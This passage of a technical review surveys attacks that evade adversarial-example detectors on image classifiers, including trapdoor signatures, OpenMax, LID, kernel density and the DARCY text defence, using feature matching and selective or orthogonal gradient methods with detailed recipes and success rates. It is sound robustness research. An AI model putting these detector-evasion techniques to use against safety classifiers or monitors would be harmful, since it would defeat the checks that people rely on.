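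Another test used Show and Tell, a system that writes captions for photographs and builds on a classifier called Inception-V3. On a measure of agreement with captions written by people, its captions scored 103 for unaltered photographs and 3 for pure noise. Photographs that PGD had altered to mislead Inception-V3 still scored 48. The captioning system used a fine-tuned copy of Inception-V3, so the attack may have lost some of its effect. But when the researchers attacked that copy directly, the score was still 32, compared with 95 without an attack.

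Ganeshan and colleagues designed an attack that removes this information. At every layer, it lowers the activations that were above average in the source image and raises those that were below. They measured the change in activations by cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Just before the logits of ResNet-152, the distance between the activations of the source and altered images was 0.81 for the new attack and 0.37 to 0.60 for the versions of PGD.

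However, this attack has no target image. It moves the activations away from the source's but not towards those of any natural image, so a detector could still flag them as unusual. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *CAA* that existing adversarial images normally differ considerably from natural ones in feature space, which makes it hard for them to evade detection.

### OpenMax and the average of a class

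Bendale and Boult introduced OpenMax in 2016 to handle objects from classes absent from the classifier's training data. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so even a picture of random noise gets one of their labels. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class. The defender averages the logits of the correctly classified training images in each class. The further an image's logits lie from a class's average, the more of that class's score OpenMax transfers to "unknown". OpenMax normally uses the logits, but it can also use deeper layers.

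In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult attacked OpenMax with a form of logit matching they named the logits optimized targeting system, or LOTS. It scales each gradient step so that the largest change to a pixel value is 1. The attack succeeds when the image gets the desired label and fails if this takes more than 500 steps. It has no perturbation bound, but stopping at the first success keeps the changes small.

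The researchers compared two targets on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. One was an invented list of logits, with 100 for the desired class and −100 for each of the other 999. The other was the average that OpenMax stores for the desired class. They took eight photographs and four images without recognisable content, and tried to move each one into every other class. Averaged over the images, the success rates were:

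| Target logits | Softmax, photographs | OpenMax, photographs | Softmax, unrecognisable images | OpenMax, unrecognisable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 99.9% | 81.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| Class average | 99.4% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

OpenMax stopped nearly a fifth of the attacks on photographs when they used the invented target, but it was no harder to fool than softmax when they used the class average. The success rate rose most for a photograph of a marmot, from 64.5% to 99.5%. An attacker may not need the stored averages, because Rozsa and colleagues expected the average of several correctly classified images to work about as well.

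Twelve images are a small sample, though each was tested with about a thousand classes. Many of the successes may have been narrow, because the attack stopped as soon as OpenMax ranked the target class first. In one case, OpenMax labeled the original image a stingray with a probability of 92% and the altered version a goldfish with a probability of only 29%. A defender could reject labels with low probability, but this would also reject some natural images. OpenMax classified one photograph of a bee correctly with a probability of only 15.5%.

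An attacker can find a target even more easily for Max-Mahalanobis centre classifiers, the defence mentioned earlier that Tramèr and colleagues broke by minimising the distance to the wrong classes' fixed reference vectors. The defender chooses these vectors, or centres, before training, so an attacker who knows the model can read off the target without collecting any images. It does not matter whether a natural image ever produced the target, because the classifier has no detector and simply picks the class with the nearest centre.

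### Trapdoors

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) planted weaknesses in the classifier so that attacks would leave a recognisable trace. An attack should find these weaknesses, called trapdoors or honeypots, more easily than the classifier's natural ones.

For each class, the defender picks a pattern, such as five small squares of random noise scattered over the image, and blends it in at 10% strength, so a pixel value of 120 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 128. The defender then trains the classifier to label natural images correctly and to label any image with the "dog" pattern as a dog. In the experiments, the classifier assigned at least 97% of images with a pattern to that pattern's class, while accuracy on natural images fell by at most about one percentage point.

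Images with the same pattern produce similar hidden activations. Write $\phi(x)$ for the activations just before the logits and $\Delta_t$ for the pattern of class $t$. The defender averages over many images to obtain the trapdoor's signature

$$S_t=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x+\Delta_t)\big]$$

and rejects an image with predicted label $t$ if

$$\cos\big(\phi(x),S_t\big)>\tau_t$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction. The defender sets the threshold $\tau_t$ to allow a chosen false positive rate.

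Training with the pattern should create a large dip in the loss for "dog" that a gradient attack can reach from almost any image. An attack that minimises this loss then tends to produce activations like those of the patterned images, and the defence depends on this tendency.

Shan and colleagues tested this with six standard attacks on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a face dataset with 1,283 classes. With a trapdoor for every class and a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from each attack. On CIFAR-10 it caught every PGD image. Removing the trapdoors from a copy of the classifier did not help the attacker much, because images made on that copy fooled the defended classifier at most 6.7% of the time.

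The researchers also proved that, under their assumptions, an image whose activations are close enough to those of patterned images will very probably get the planted label. They acknowledged that this does not prove that every attack must produce such activations. An attacker can instead aim for the activations of natural dog photographs, which are still in the class but don't resemble the signature.

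### Steering away from the signature

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, used the gradient of the detector's score rather than copying natural activations. The first version of the attack maximised the cross-entropy for the correct label minus 8 times the similarity to the signature. It ran for 100 steps with a bound of 8/255.

Carlini measured the result by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher detector score than a random natural one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, and the new attack reduced it to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of loss without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

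A weighted sum can spend too much of the perturbation on one task and neglect the other. With a weight of 5 on the similarity, the attack paid too little attention to the detector, and with 10 it paid too much. Carlini therefore replaced the sum with two alternating steps:

1. If the image already has a wrong label, reduce its similarity to the signature.
2. If it still has the correct label, increase the cross-entropy, but first remove the part of the step that lies along the detector's gradient.

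The second step can then change the label without undoing the progress against the detector, as long as the steps are small. The AUC fell to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images at a 10% false positive rate. The attack took Carlini two and a half hours, from first opening the code to the final result.

An attacker does not need to know the signature either. Carlini instead made ordinary adversarial images and averaged their activations. Because the trapdoor attracts such images, the average activation approximates its signature. This estimate should be more accurate when the trapdoor works better.

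An AUC of 0.02 means that, in 98% of random pairs of one natural and one adversarial image, the natural image resembles the trapdoor more. A detector that also rejected images with unusually low similarity would therefore probably catch many of Carlini's images. The attacker could respond by stopping once the similarity reached the natural range, which is close to what a matching attack does.

### The amended defence

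Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini before publishing the final version of their paper, and added two countermeasures. The detector can compare the signature with a random sample of the activations instead of all of them, and change the sample at any time. Each class can also have several trapdoors.

Sampling helps because an image can have low similarity to the signature overall but high similarity on some of the activations. Suppose the signature is (4, 4, 0, 0) and the attacker's image has activations (2, 2, 6, 6). The similarity over all four activations is 0.32, but over the first two it is 1.

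On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature evaded the original detector nearly 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the activations. Extra trapdoors made little difference. Against an attacker who had to estimate the signature, combining sampling with multiple trapdoors reduced the success rate to below 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary.

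Carlini's paper calls the break partial because it covers only the original version of the defence. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later evaded a version that ignores a random sample of neurons, and the defence's creators confirmed this.

### A natural target among decoys

A trapdoor gives the class "dog" two kinds of activations, those of natural dog photographs and those of the decoy. A loss that depends only on the label does not distinguish between them. Even matching logits may not be enough, because very different activations can produce the same logits. The MNIST classifier in the trapdoor experiments, for example, has 512 activations before its ten logits.

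A smaller invented classifier has three hidden activations. Its dog logit is the sum of the first and third, and its cat logit is the second. The trapdoor signature for "dog" is (1, 1, 6), and the detector rejects an image labelled "dog" if the similarity between the image's activations and the signature is above 0.8.

| Image | Hidden activations | Dog logit | Cat logit | Similarity to signature | Outcome |
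|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, a natural cat | 0, 6, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.32 | accepted as cat |
| Target, a natural dog | 6, 1, 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.34 | accepted as dog |
| Source after ordinary PGD | 0.5, 1.5, 6.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.99 | rejected |
| Source after matching activations | 5.6, 1.2, 1.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.40 | accepted as dog |

The signature would produce logits of 7 for dog and 1 for cat, exactly like the target. An attacker who copied only the target's logits could therefore end up at the decoy, and probably would if the decoy were easier to reach. An attacker who copies the hidden activations has little reason to go there, because the signature is 7.1 away from the target, hardly closer than the source at 7.8. The matched image is only 0.5 away.

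This works only if the target is a natural image. If the attacker used another adversarial image labelled "dog" as the target, its activations would probably lie near the trapdoor, so the detector would reject even an image that matched them perfectly. The attacker does not need the training data, which Shan and colleagues assume is unavailable, because any new photograph of a dog that the detector accepts can serve as a target.

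### The Feature-Indistinguishable Attack

*Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) bases an attack on this difference between natural activations and decoys. In a preparation phase, the attacker makes adversarial images and submits them to the defended classifier. The images that the detector flags show which activations to avoid. The attacker also estimates $\mu_t$, the average activations of natural images in the target class.

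In outline, the attack then minimises

$$d\big(\phi(x'),\mu_t\big)-\lambda\sum_j d\big(\phi(x'),\phi(a_j)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, the $a_j$ are the flagged images, $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term brings the activations closer to the natural average, and the second moves them away from the decoys.

On its own, the second term could move an image away from the decoys in any direction, including towards activations that no natural image produces. He and colleagues therefore add a constraint that keeps the activations within the distribution of those from natural images of the target class. The constraint also reduces the risk of aiming at an average that resembles none of the images used to compute it.

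He and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, presumably referring to the detector, since an attacker needs the classifier's weights to compute activations and follow their gradient. The attack requires the detector's decisions on the submitted images but not its signatures, patterns or gradient. Carlini's second method also works without the signature, but it only moves images away from the estimated trapdoor, without giving them a natural target to move toward.

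The researchers tested several configurations and variants of the trapdoor defence and report that the attack evaded them effectively. There is a simple reason why comparing only a random sample of activations should do little against a good match. For any sample $A$ of the activations,

$$\lVert\phi_A(x')-\phi_A(x_t)\rVert\le\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x_t)\rVert$$

where $x_t$ is a natural target image. If all the activations are close to the target's, those in the sample are close too, whichever ones the detector picks. The same holds for multiple trapdoors, because the copy resembles each signature about as little as the target does. A rough match gives less protection, since its remaining errors could be concentrated in the activations that the detector happens to sample.

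Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, applied a similar idea to text. DARCY plants trapdoor words in a text classifier and trains a second network to recognise the attacks they attract. These attacks add the same short sequence of words, called a trigger, to every text. Peng and colleagues tested candidate triggers one word at a time, kept those for which the detector's output stayed similar to its output on natural texts, and chose the one that misled the classifier most. The attack matches the detector's output rather than the classifier's hidden activations.

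On film reviews classified by a convolutional network, the detector caught 99.5% of texts with ordinary triggers but only 1.7% of those with the new ones, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 0.7%. The attack was weaker on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. The detector caught 36.1% of texts with the new triggers there, with 19.6% false positives. On another collection of reviews, a detector built on the language model BERT caught every text with a new trigger, but it also rejected every natural text.

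### Distances to natural neighbours

A detector can also compare an image with many individual natural images instead of an average or a signature. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, whose classification Sitawarin and Wagner defeated on MNIST, does this with the neighbours' labels. Another detector uses only the distances to the neighbours. It estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), roughly the number of directions in which the natural images around a point spread out. If $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

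$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimate of about 3.3, while neighbours at 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give about 19. The second pattern can arise when an image lies away from the natural ones, at nearly the same distance from all of them, so an unusually high estimate is a sign of tampering.

Shan and colleagues compared their trapdoor detector with LID on four datasets. At a 5% false positive rate, LID caught 81% to 91% of Carlini and Wagner images. They then raised the attack's confidence setting from 0 to 50, which requires the wrong class's logit to exceed every other logit by a wide margin. LID's detection rate fell below 2% on all four datasets, even though the attack took no account of the detector and copied no natural image. This may be because the default attack stops near the boundary between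 classes, where natural images are rare, while a more confident image lies further inside the wrong class. The trapdoor detector, which uses decoys, still caught 97% to 100% of the confident images.

Matching is a more reliable way to evade a detector that uses distances. If the copy's representation is at distance $d$ from the target's, its distance to any natural image differs from the target's by at most $d$. If the target has neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and $d$ is 0.05, the copy's LID estimate from the same neighbours would be between about 2.5 and 4.6, still far below 19. But both LID and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors normally use several layers, so the attacker has to keep $d$ small at each one. These can include early layers, which are harder to match.

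## Attacks that use the detector's own gradient

The main alternative to matching is to add the detector's score to the classifier's loss and follow the gradient of the sum. This attack needs no target image and works regardless of what the detector measures, as long as the detector has a usable gradient.

### A joint loss for both tasks

For a chosen wrong label $t$, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x',t)+\lambda\,g(x')$$

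over all images $x'$ within the perturbation bound. $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss, which falls as the probability of $t$ rises. $g$ is the detector's score, shifted so that the detector accepts an image when $g(x')$ is below zero. The weight λ controls how strongly the detector's score influences each step.

Carlini and Wagner used losses of this general kind in their 2017 study of ten detectors. All ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked, though some forced larger changes to the image. The attacks had no fixed perturbation bound. They searched for the successful altered image with the smallest Euclidean distance from the original, so a useful detector would increase that distance.

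One attack on a detector that is a separate neural network merges the detector and the original classifier into a single classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. The logit of the extra class is the highest ordinary logit multiplied by $1+Z_D$, where $Z_D$ is the detector's output and is positive when the detector rejects the image. If the highest ordinary logit is 6 and $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 9, so the merged classifier labels the image adversarial. If $Z_D$ is −0.5, the extra class has a logit of 3 and the image keeps its ordinary label. An image that the merged classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen ordinary class therefore both fools the original classifier and evades the detector. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, at an average distance of 2.31 from the original image, compared with 2.05 when there was no detector.

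### A worked case: kernel density

Another of the ten detectors estimates how common an image's activations are among training images of the class that the classifier assigns to it. With $\phi$ for the last hidden layer and $X_t$ for the training images of class $t$, its score is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(s)\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

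Each training image contributes almost 1 if its activations are close to those of $x$ and almost 0 if they are far away. σ sets how fast the contribution falls with distance. The detector rejects images with a low score.

Suppose σ is 1 and the class has four training images. A natural image at squared distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from them scores 0.28. An adversarial image at squared distances of 4, 5, 6 and 8 scores only 0.007. Scores can differ by such large factors that Carlini and Wagner worked with the logarithm and added the penalty

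$$\ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\ln \mathrm{KDE}(x')-m,\;0\big)$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\ln\mathrm{KDE}$ on the training images. If $m$ is 1.5, the adversarial image has a penalty of about 3.5 and the natural one has none. The penalty stops at zero once an image looks more typical than half of the training images, so the attack does not spend further changes on making it more typical still.

The attack ran in two phases. The first made an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually caught. The second started from that image and minimised the distance to the original image plus a constant times the sum of the classifier's loss and the penalty. Using two phases allowed a different constant in each. To save time, the attack computed the density from 100 randomly chosen training images.

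On MNIST the resulting images passed the detector, but their average distance from the originals rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against an attacker who ignored it. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density than the original.

This detector uses only the last hidden layer, so copying a natural image's activations at that layer should evade it too. The direct attack has more freedom because it can end up in any dense region of the wrong class, rather than having to match one particular image.

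### Why the weight is hard to set

The merged classifier did not work against every detector. One of the ten randomly switches off units in the network and measures how much the class probabilities vary between runs. When Carlini and Wagner merged this measure with the classifier, the detector still caught 60% of the images. They attributed this to the detector's use of probabilities instead of logits, which makes the measure vary so much in size that no constant in the loss suits it.

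They solved the problem by dropping the detector's score from the loss. Instead, they sampled many fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and optimized the image against the average of their losses. If nearly all versions give the same wrong label, the probabilities vary little between them and the detector accepts the image. This attack produced the 98% success rate mentioned earlier. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images were about five times larger than in attacks on the network without the detector, but still invisible.

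An image with only two pixel values shows how narrow the range of useful weights can be. Let the gradient of the classifier's loss be $a=(3,1)$ and the gradient of the detector's score be $b=(-2,1)$. The two conflict, since $a\cdot b=-5$. A small step against the joint gradient $a+\lambda b$ reduces the classifier's loss in proportion to

$$a\cdot(a+\lambda b)=10-5\lambda$$

and the detector's score in proportion to

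$$b\cdot(a+\lambda b)=5\lambda-5$$

Both fall only if λ is between 1 and 2. If the classifier's gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its size, as happens with cross-entropy once the classifier confidently predicts the wrong label, λ must instead be between 0.1 and 0.2. No fixed λ lies in both ranges.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that the attacker does not know a suitable λ in advance and that λ has to work at both the beginning and the end of the attack. Early attacks on undefended classifiers used a similar weight to balance the size of the change against the classifier's loss, which PGD removed by fixing a bound on the size and optimising only the loss. A detector brings the weight back because clipping pixel values can keep the change within a bound, but it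 cannot guarantee that the classifier outputs a particular label or that the detector accepts the image.

### Wasted perturbation

A poor choice of λ often leads to what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. For example, an image might have a detector score of −4, far below the threshold of zero, while the classifier still labels it correctly. Lowering the score from just below zero to −4 used up part of the perturbation bound without helping the attack.

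Tramèr and colleagues found similar wasted effort in the published attack on the 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues. In one version of that defence, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and a separate network for that label decides whether to accept it. Once the classifier chose a wrong label, the attack raised the highest score among the networks for the wrong classes, even if that score came from a network for a different label and did not affect the decision.

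The improved attack chose one wrong class at the start. It targeted the classifier until that class led by a small margin, and then targeted only that class's network. At a 5% false positive rate, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

Bryniarski and colleagues turned this switching into a general method, selective projected gradient descent. Each step follows the gradient of the classifier's loss if the classifier does not yet give the image the label $t$, and the gradient of the detector's score if it does. Because the attack never adds the two gradients, their relative size doesn't matter and there is no λ to set.

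### Removing the part of a step that undoes the other task

Selective steps can still cancel out. If the classifier's and detector's gradients point in nearly opposite directions, a step that produces the desired label raises the detector's score, and the next step lowers the score but undoes the label change. Orthogonal projected gradient descent applies the correction from Carlini's attack on trapdoors to both kinds of step, so that, to a first approximation, neither changes the quantity the other is meant to improve.

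With $a$ and $b$ as before, the attacker wants a step on the classifier's loss that does not affect the detector's score. Subtract some multiple of $b$ from $a$ to get $v=a-kb$. A small step of size α against $v$ changes the detector's score by about $-\alpha\,v\cdot b$, which is zero if

$$(a-kb)\cdot b=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

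For a step on the detector's score, $a$ and $b$ swap places. In the example, $k$ is −5/5 = −1, so $v=(3,1)+(-2,1)=(1,2)$. With a step size of 0.1, the four possible steps have these effects:

| Step | Change to the two pixel values | Change in classifier's loss | Change in detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the classifier, ordinary | −0.3, −0.1 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| On the detector, ordinary | +0.2, −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
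| On the classifier, orthogonal | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| On the detector, orthogonal | +0.05, −0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |

One ordinary step of each type lowers the classifier's loss by 0.5, with no net change in the detector's score. One orthogonal step of each type also lowers the loss by 0.5, but reduces the score by 0.25 as well.

Projection reduces a step's progress to $\sin^2\theta$ of what the full gradient would achieve, where θ is the angle between the gradients. At 170 degrees, that is 3%. The formula also removes the shared part when the gradients agree, even though that part would help with both tasks. The calculation holds only for small steps, and clipping, or taking the sign of the step, can bring some of the conflict back.

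### Four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors that nobody had fully broken before. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector did not flag it. The table gives the success rates at a false positive rate of 5% and a perturbation bound of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255.

| Detector | Earlier attacks | Selective | Orthogonal |
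|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

At the more common bound of about 8/255, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Most of the detectors remained vulnerable even with a much stricter threshold. When the trapdoor detector rejected half of all natural images, the orthogonal attack still succeeded 93% of the time at the smaller bound.

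Dense-layer analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the classifier's hidden activations. Against this detector, the simpler method did more than twice as well as the orthogonal one at the smaller bound, so projection is not always an improvement. The drawback of projection described above is one possible reason, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. A matching attack would also be a natural choice because the detector's input is the classifier's activations, but the study did not include one.

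The sensitivity detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. It is based on the assumption that adversarial images lie near sharply curved class boundaries, where the two classifiers are likely to disagree.

The steganalysis detector is based on methods for finding messages hidden in pictures. It counts how often one difference between neighbouring pixels follows another, and looks for unnatural patterns in those counts. Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild this detector with a small neural network in place of its original group of classifiers. They also replaced the counting with a differentiable approximation to get a gradient. The 98.8% result is therefore good evidence that an attacker can make the pixel statistics look natural, but weaker evidence about the detector as published. The rebuilt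 detector could process only one image per second, so they ran only one of the two attacks.

Despite these results, Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly, since another defence may call for a different way of avoiding waste.

### A detector that counts attack steps

Hu and colleagues designed their 2019 detector to make a joint loss fail. It rejects an image if random noise changes the class probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label. It counts the steps both to one particular other class and to any other class. Natural images tend to pass because random noise rarely moves them in a harmful direction and a gradient attack finds such a direction quickly.

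Hu and colleagues also designed an attack on their own detector, with the loss

$$\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4$$

- $L_1$ moves the image to the wrong class. Its goal is the source's own class probabilities with the correct and wrong classes swapped, which keeps the confidence natural and so already resembles matching.
- $L_2$ is the average change in the probabilities under noise.
- $L_3$ is low if a single gradient step towards another class nearly reaches it.
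- $L_4$ is low if a single step away from the current label is enough to lose it.

Setting λ to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 was enough for the attack to fool the classifier almost every time. At a 20% false positive rate, the detector still caught at least 49% of the adversarial images on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, with small optimisation steps, the noise check alone caught 58.5% of the PGD images and the count of steps to a particular class caught 20.5%. With optimisation steps ten times larger, the noise check caught 6.6% and the step count caught 72.4%. The larger steps moved the images further from the boundary, which made them more resistant to noise but easier to detect with the step count.

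Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce four such terms together. Balancing even two is often hard, and they suspected that the first term dominated the others because only it had its own weight. $L_3$ and $L_4$ also relied on BPDA. The PGD code in this evaluation lacked the sign function. The detector's own step counter lacked it too, so the count depended on the size of the gradient as well as the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have been more effective with the sign included.

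### Searching between two images

Their own attack did not use a joint loss or the detector's gradient. It relied on the two checks rejecting different images. A very confident adversarial image fails only the step count, while an image just past the class boundary fails only the noise check, so an image somewhere between them may pass both.

The attacker first runs 100 steps of PGD to make a confident adversarial image $x'$, and then looks along the straight line from the source $x$:

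$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x$$

This is the source image at α = 0 and the confident image at α = 1. Along the line between them, each pixel's value lies between its values at the two ends, so every image on the line stays within the perturbation bound.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes per image, since the detector runs an attack of its own every time, and it sometimes missed a value that a finer search would have found. They switched to a binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it. In an invented case where the detector allows a change of 0.4 under noise and at most 10 steps, the search could go like this:

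| α | Change under noise | Steps to change the label | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 18 | too far from the boundary, so search nearer the source |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 4 | too close to the boundary, so search nearer the confident image |
| 0.375 | 0.3 | 9 | both checks passed |

If an image fails both checks, the attacker makes a new confident image and starts again.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked images. The ImageNet result matters more because Hu and colleagues had recommended the detector only for datasets whose natural images are robust to noise and lie close to class boundaries. They had found that CIFAR-10 met neither condition. Both results use the original evaluation's perturbation bound of 0.1, which is about three times the usual 8/255 and often leaves visible distortion.

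The method suits this detector but not detectors in general. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* tested the attack on a detector based on local linearity and found that it reduced the detector's effectiveness only slightly.

### Would a feature adversary have worked?

Tramèr and colleagues left this question as an exercise for readers, and no published test seems to answer it directly. The nearest evidence is the weak PGD attack mentioned earlier, which simply lowers the logit of the correct class. The search tool by Yao and colleagues selected this attack over logit matching.

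That attack left an accuracy of 3.07%, compared with 0% for the binary search, but its perturbations were limited to 8/255 instead of 0.1, so the figures do not show which attack is stronger. The tool's choice also does not show that matching fails, because a standard set of four attacks, none of them designed for this detector, had already cut accuracy to 6.25%, and no other method could have lowered it much further.

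There is a theoretical reason to expect partial success. The step counter follows the gradient of cross-entropy, which for class $k$ is

$$J^{\top}(p-e_k)$$

where $J$ holds the rates at which the logits change with each pixel value, $p$ is the list of class probabilities, and $e_k$ is 1 for class $k$ and 0 for the rest. An image with the target's logits also has the target's $p$, so it avoids the excess confidence that makes the count so high for ordinary adversarial images. But $J$ can differ between the two images, and so can the number of steps. An attacker would probably need to match the logits of noisy copies as well, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the detector by Roth and colleagues, and then run the step counter to see whether the image passes.

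### Choosing an attack

When a detector is smooth and its weights are known, using its gradient directly is a better choice than matching features or logits, especially if the detector measures something outside the classifier. The steganalysis detector, for example, measures pixel statistics, and copying the hidden activations of a dog photograph doesn't make those statistics more natural. To evade the sensitivity detector by matching activations, an attacker would have to match them in two classifiers at once.

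Matching is the better attack on a detector that uses the classifier's own representation, especially if the detector's calculation is random, slow or prone to abrupt jumps. The defence by Li and colleagues is the clearest example. Directly minimising its KL divergence failed, while copying its VGG features always worked. The detector by Hu and colleagues takes about five seconds to process a natural image, so an attack that ran it at each of 100 steps would take over eight minutes per image. Matching runs only the classifier at each step, and the attacker can wait until the end to run the detector.

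An attack can fail even with a usable gradient. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four common detectors on CIFAR-10 through the detectors' own scores, which measured confidence, logits or hidden activations, and evaded each detector at least 98% of the time. Their own verifier, a second network trained on attacks against itself, let through only 57% of attacks. In a separate comparison, leaving out that training raised the share of attacks let through from 54% to 99.8%, so the protection came from the training and not from a hidden gradient. Matching the first classifier's activations would not obviously work better against the verifier, which has its own activations.

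If the detector takes the classifier's representation as input and also has a good gradient, an attacker can use matching first and then the gradient. Hosseini and colleagues did this with the detector they had retrained on mimicry images. That detector caught most images made by matching alone but failed completely once the attack targeted the detector itself.

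## What makes matching hard or insufficient

A matching attack can succeed only if some image has pixels close to the source's and a representation close to the target's. Sabour and colleagues sometimes failed to find one when working with small images and with a fine-tuned network. Matching attacks usually fail on adversarially trained networks.

### Matching on adversarially trained networks

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of attack on two ResNet-50 networks. One was trained normally, and the other was adversarially trained against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, moves each value by about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Most of the experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which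 groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

The attack minimised the Euclidean distance between the image's representation, meaning its activations just before the logits, and the target's. In the first experiment, the attacker could change the image almost without limit. The altered image reached nearly the same representation as the target on the ordinary network, but often still looked like the source. On the adversarially trained network, it came to look like the target, even when the attack started from random noise or the target came from a class absent from the training data.

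Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the attack could change the source image. On the ordinary network, the attack still came close to the target's representation with a small change. On the adversarially trained network, it could not come close until the limit was much larger than the 3 used in training. Even under a tight limit, where the match was poor, features of the target had begun to appear in the image. The researchers suggest that on such networks two images may have to look alike to have similar representations. If so, an attacker could not use an invisible change to match the representation of a different-looking image.

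Tramèr and colleagues cite this experiment as the reason their logit-matching attack would probably fail on a robust classifier, but they did not test that prediction. The experiment does not quite test it either, because Engstrom and colleagues matched a hidden layer. A classifier for Restricted ImageNet has only nine logits, which should be easier to match.

For logits, however, there is a simple argument that needs no experiment. Suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" to every image within the perturbation bound of a cat photograph. In the target, a dog photograph, the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by $g$. In every image that the attacker can reach, the cat logit is at least as high as the dog logit, so

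$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

In the earlier example of a detector that accepts gaps between 2 and 9, the target's gap was 5 and the source started 7.1 away. The copy could never come closer than 3.5, and its label would still be "cat". Matching, like any other attack, therefore cannot work on an image that the classifier labels robustly.

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned earlier labels 93.6% of unmodified images correctly and 75.28% under attack, so an attacker can cause errors on about 18% of images. The attacker may not be able to match a target on all of them, because matching is harder than changing the label. For example, if the bound allows the gap to shift by at most 6, an attacker can turn a cat photograph's gap of 5 in favour of "cat" into a gap of at most 1 in favour of "dog". The classifier then mislabels the photograph, but the detector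 still rejects it because the gap is below 2.

The attacker could respond by targeting a natural dog photograph that has a small gap. The defender would have to reset the thresholds, because a robust classifier may be less confident about natural images too. The number of the 18% that would pass depends on the target and the new thresholds.

Robustness costs accuracy, and on harder tasks it leaves the attacker more room. Engstrom and colleagues report these figures for their ResNet-50 networks, with attacks of length 3:

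| Dataset and training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |

On the full ImageNet, a defender who switched to the robust network would lose 18 percentage points of accuracy, and an attacker could still make the network misclassify more than a third of the images it otherwise gets right.

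### Detectors trained against attacks on themselves

A defender can instead keep the ordinary classifier and apply adversarial training to the detector. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector network for each class. The detector $h_k$ for class $k$ learns to output 1 for natural images of that class and 0 for images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them:

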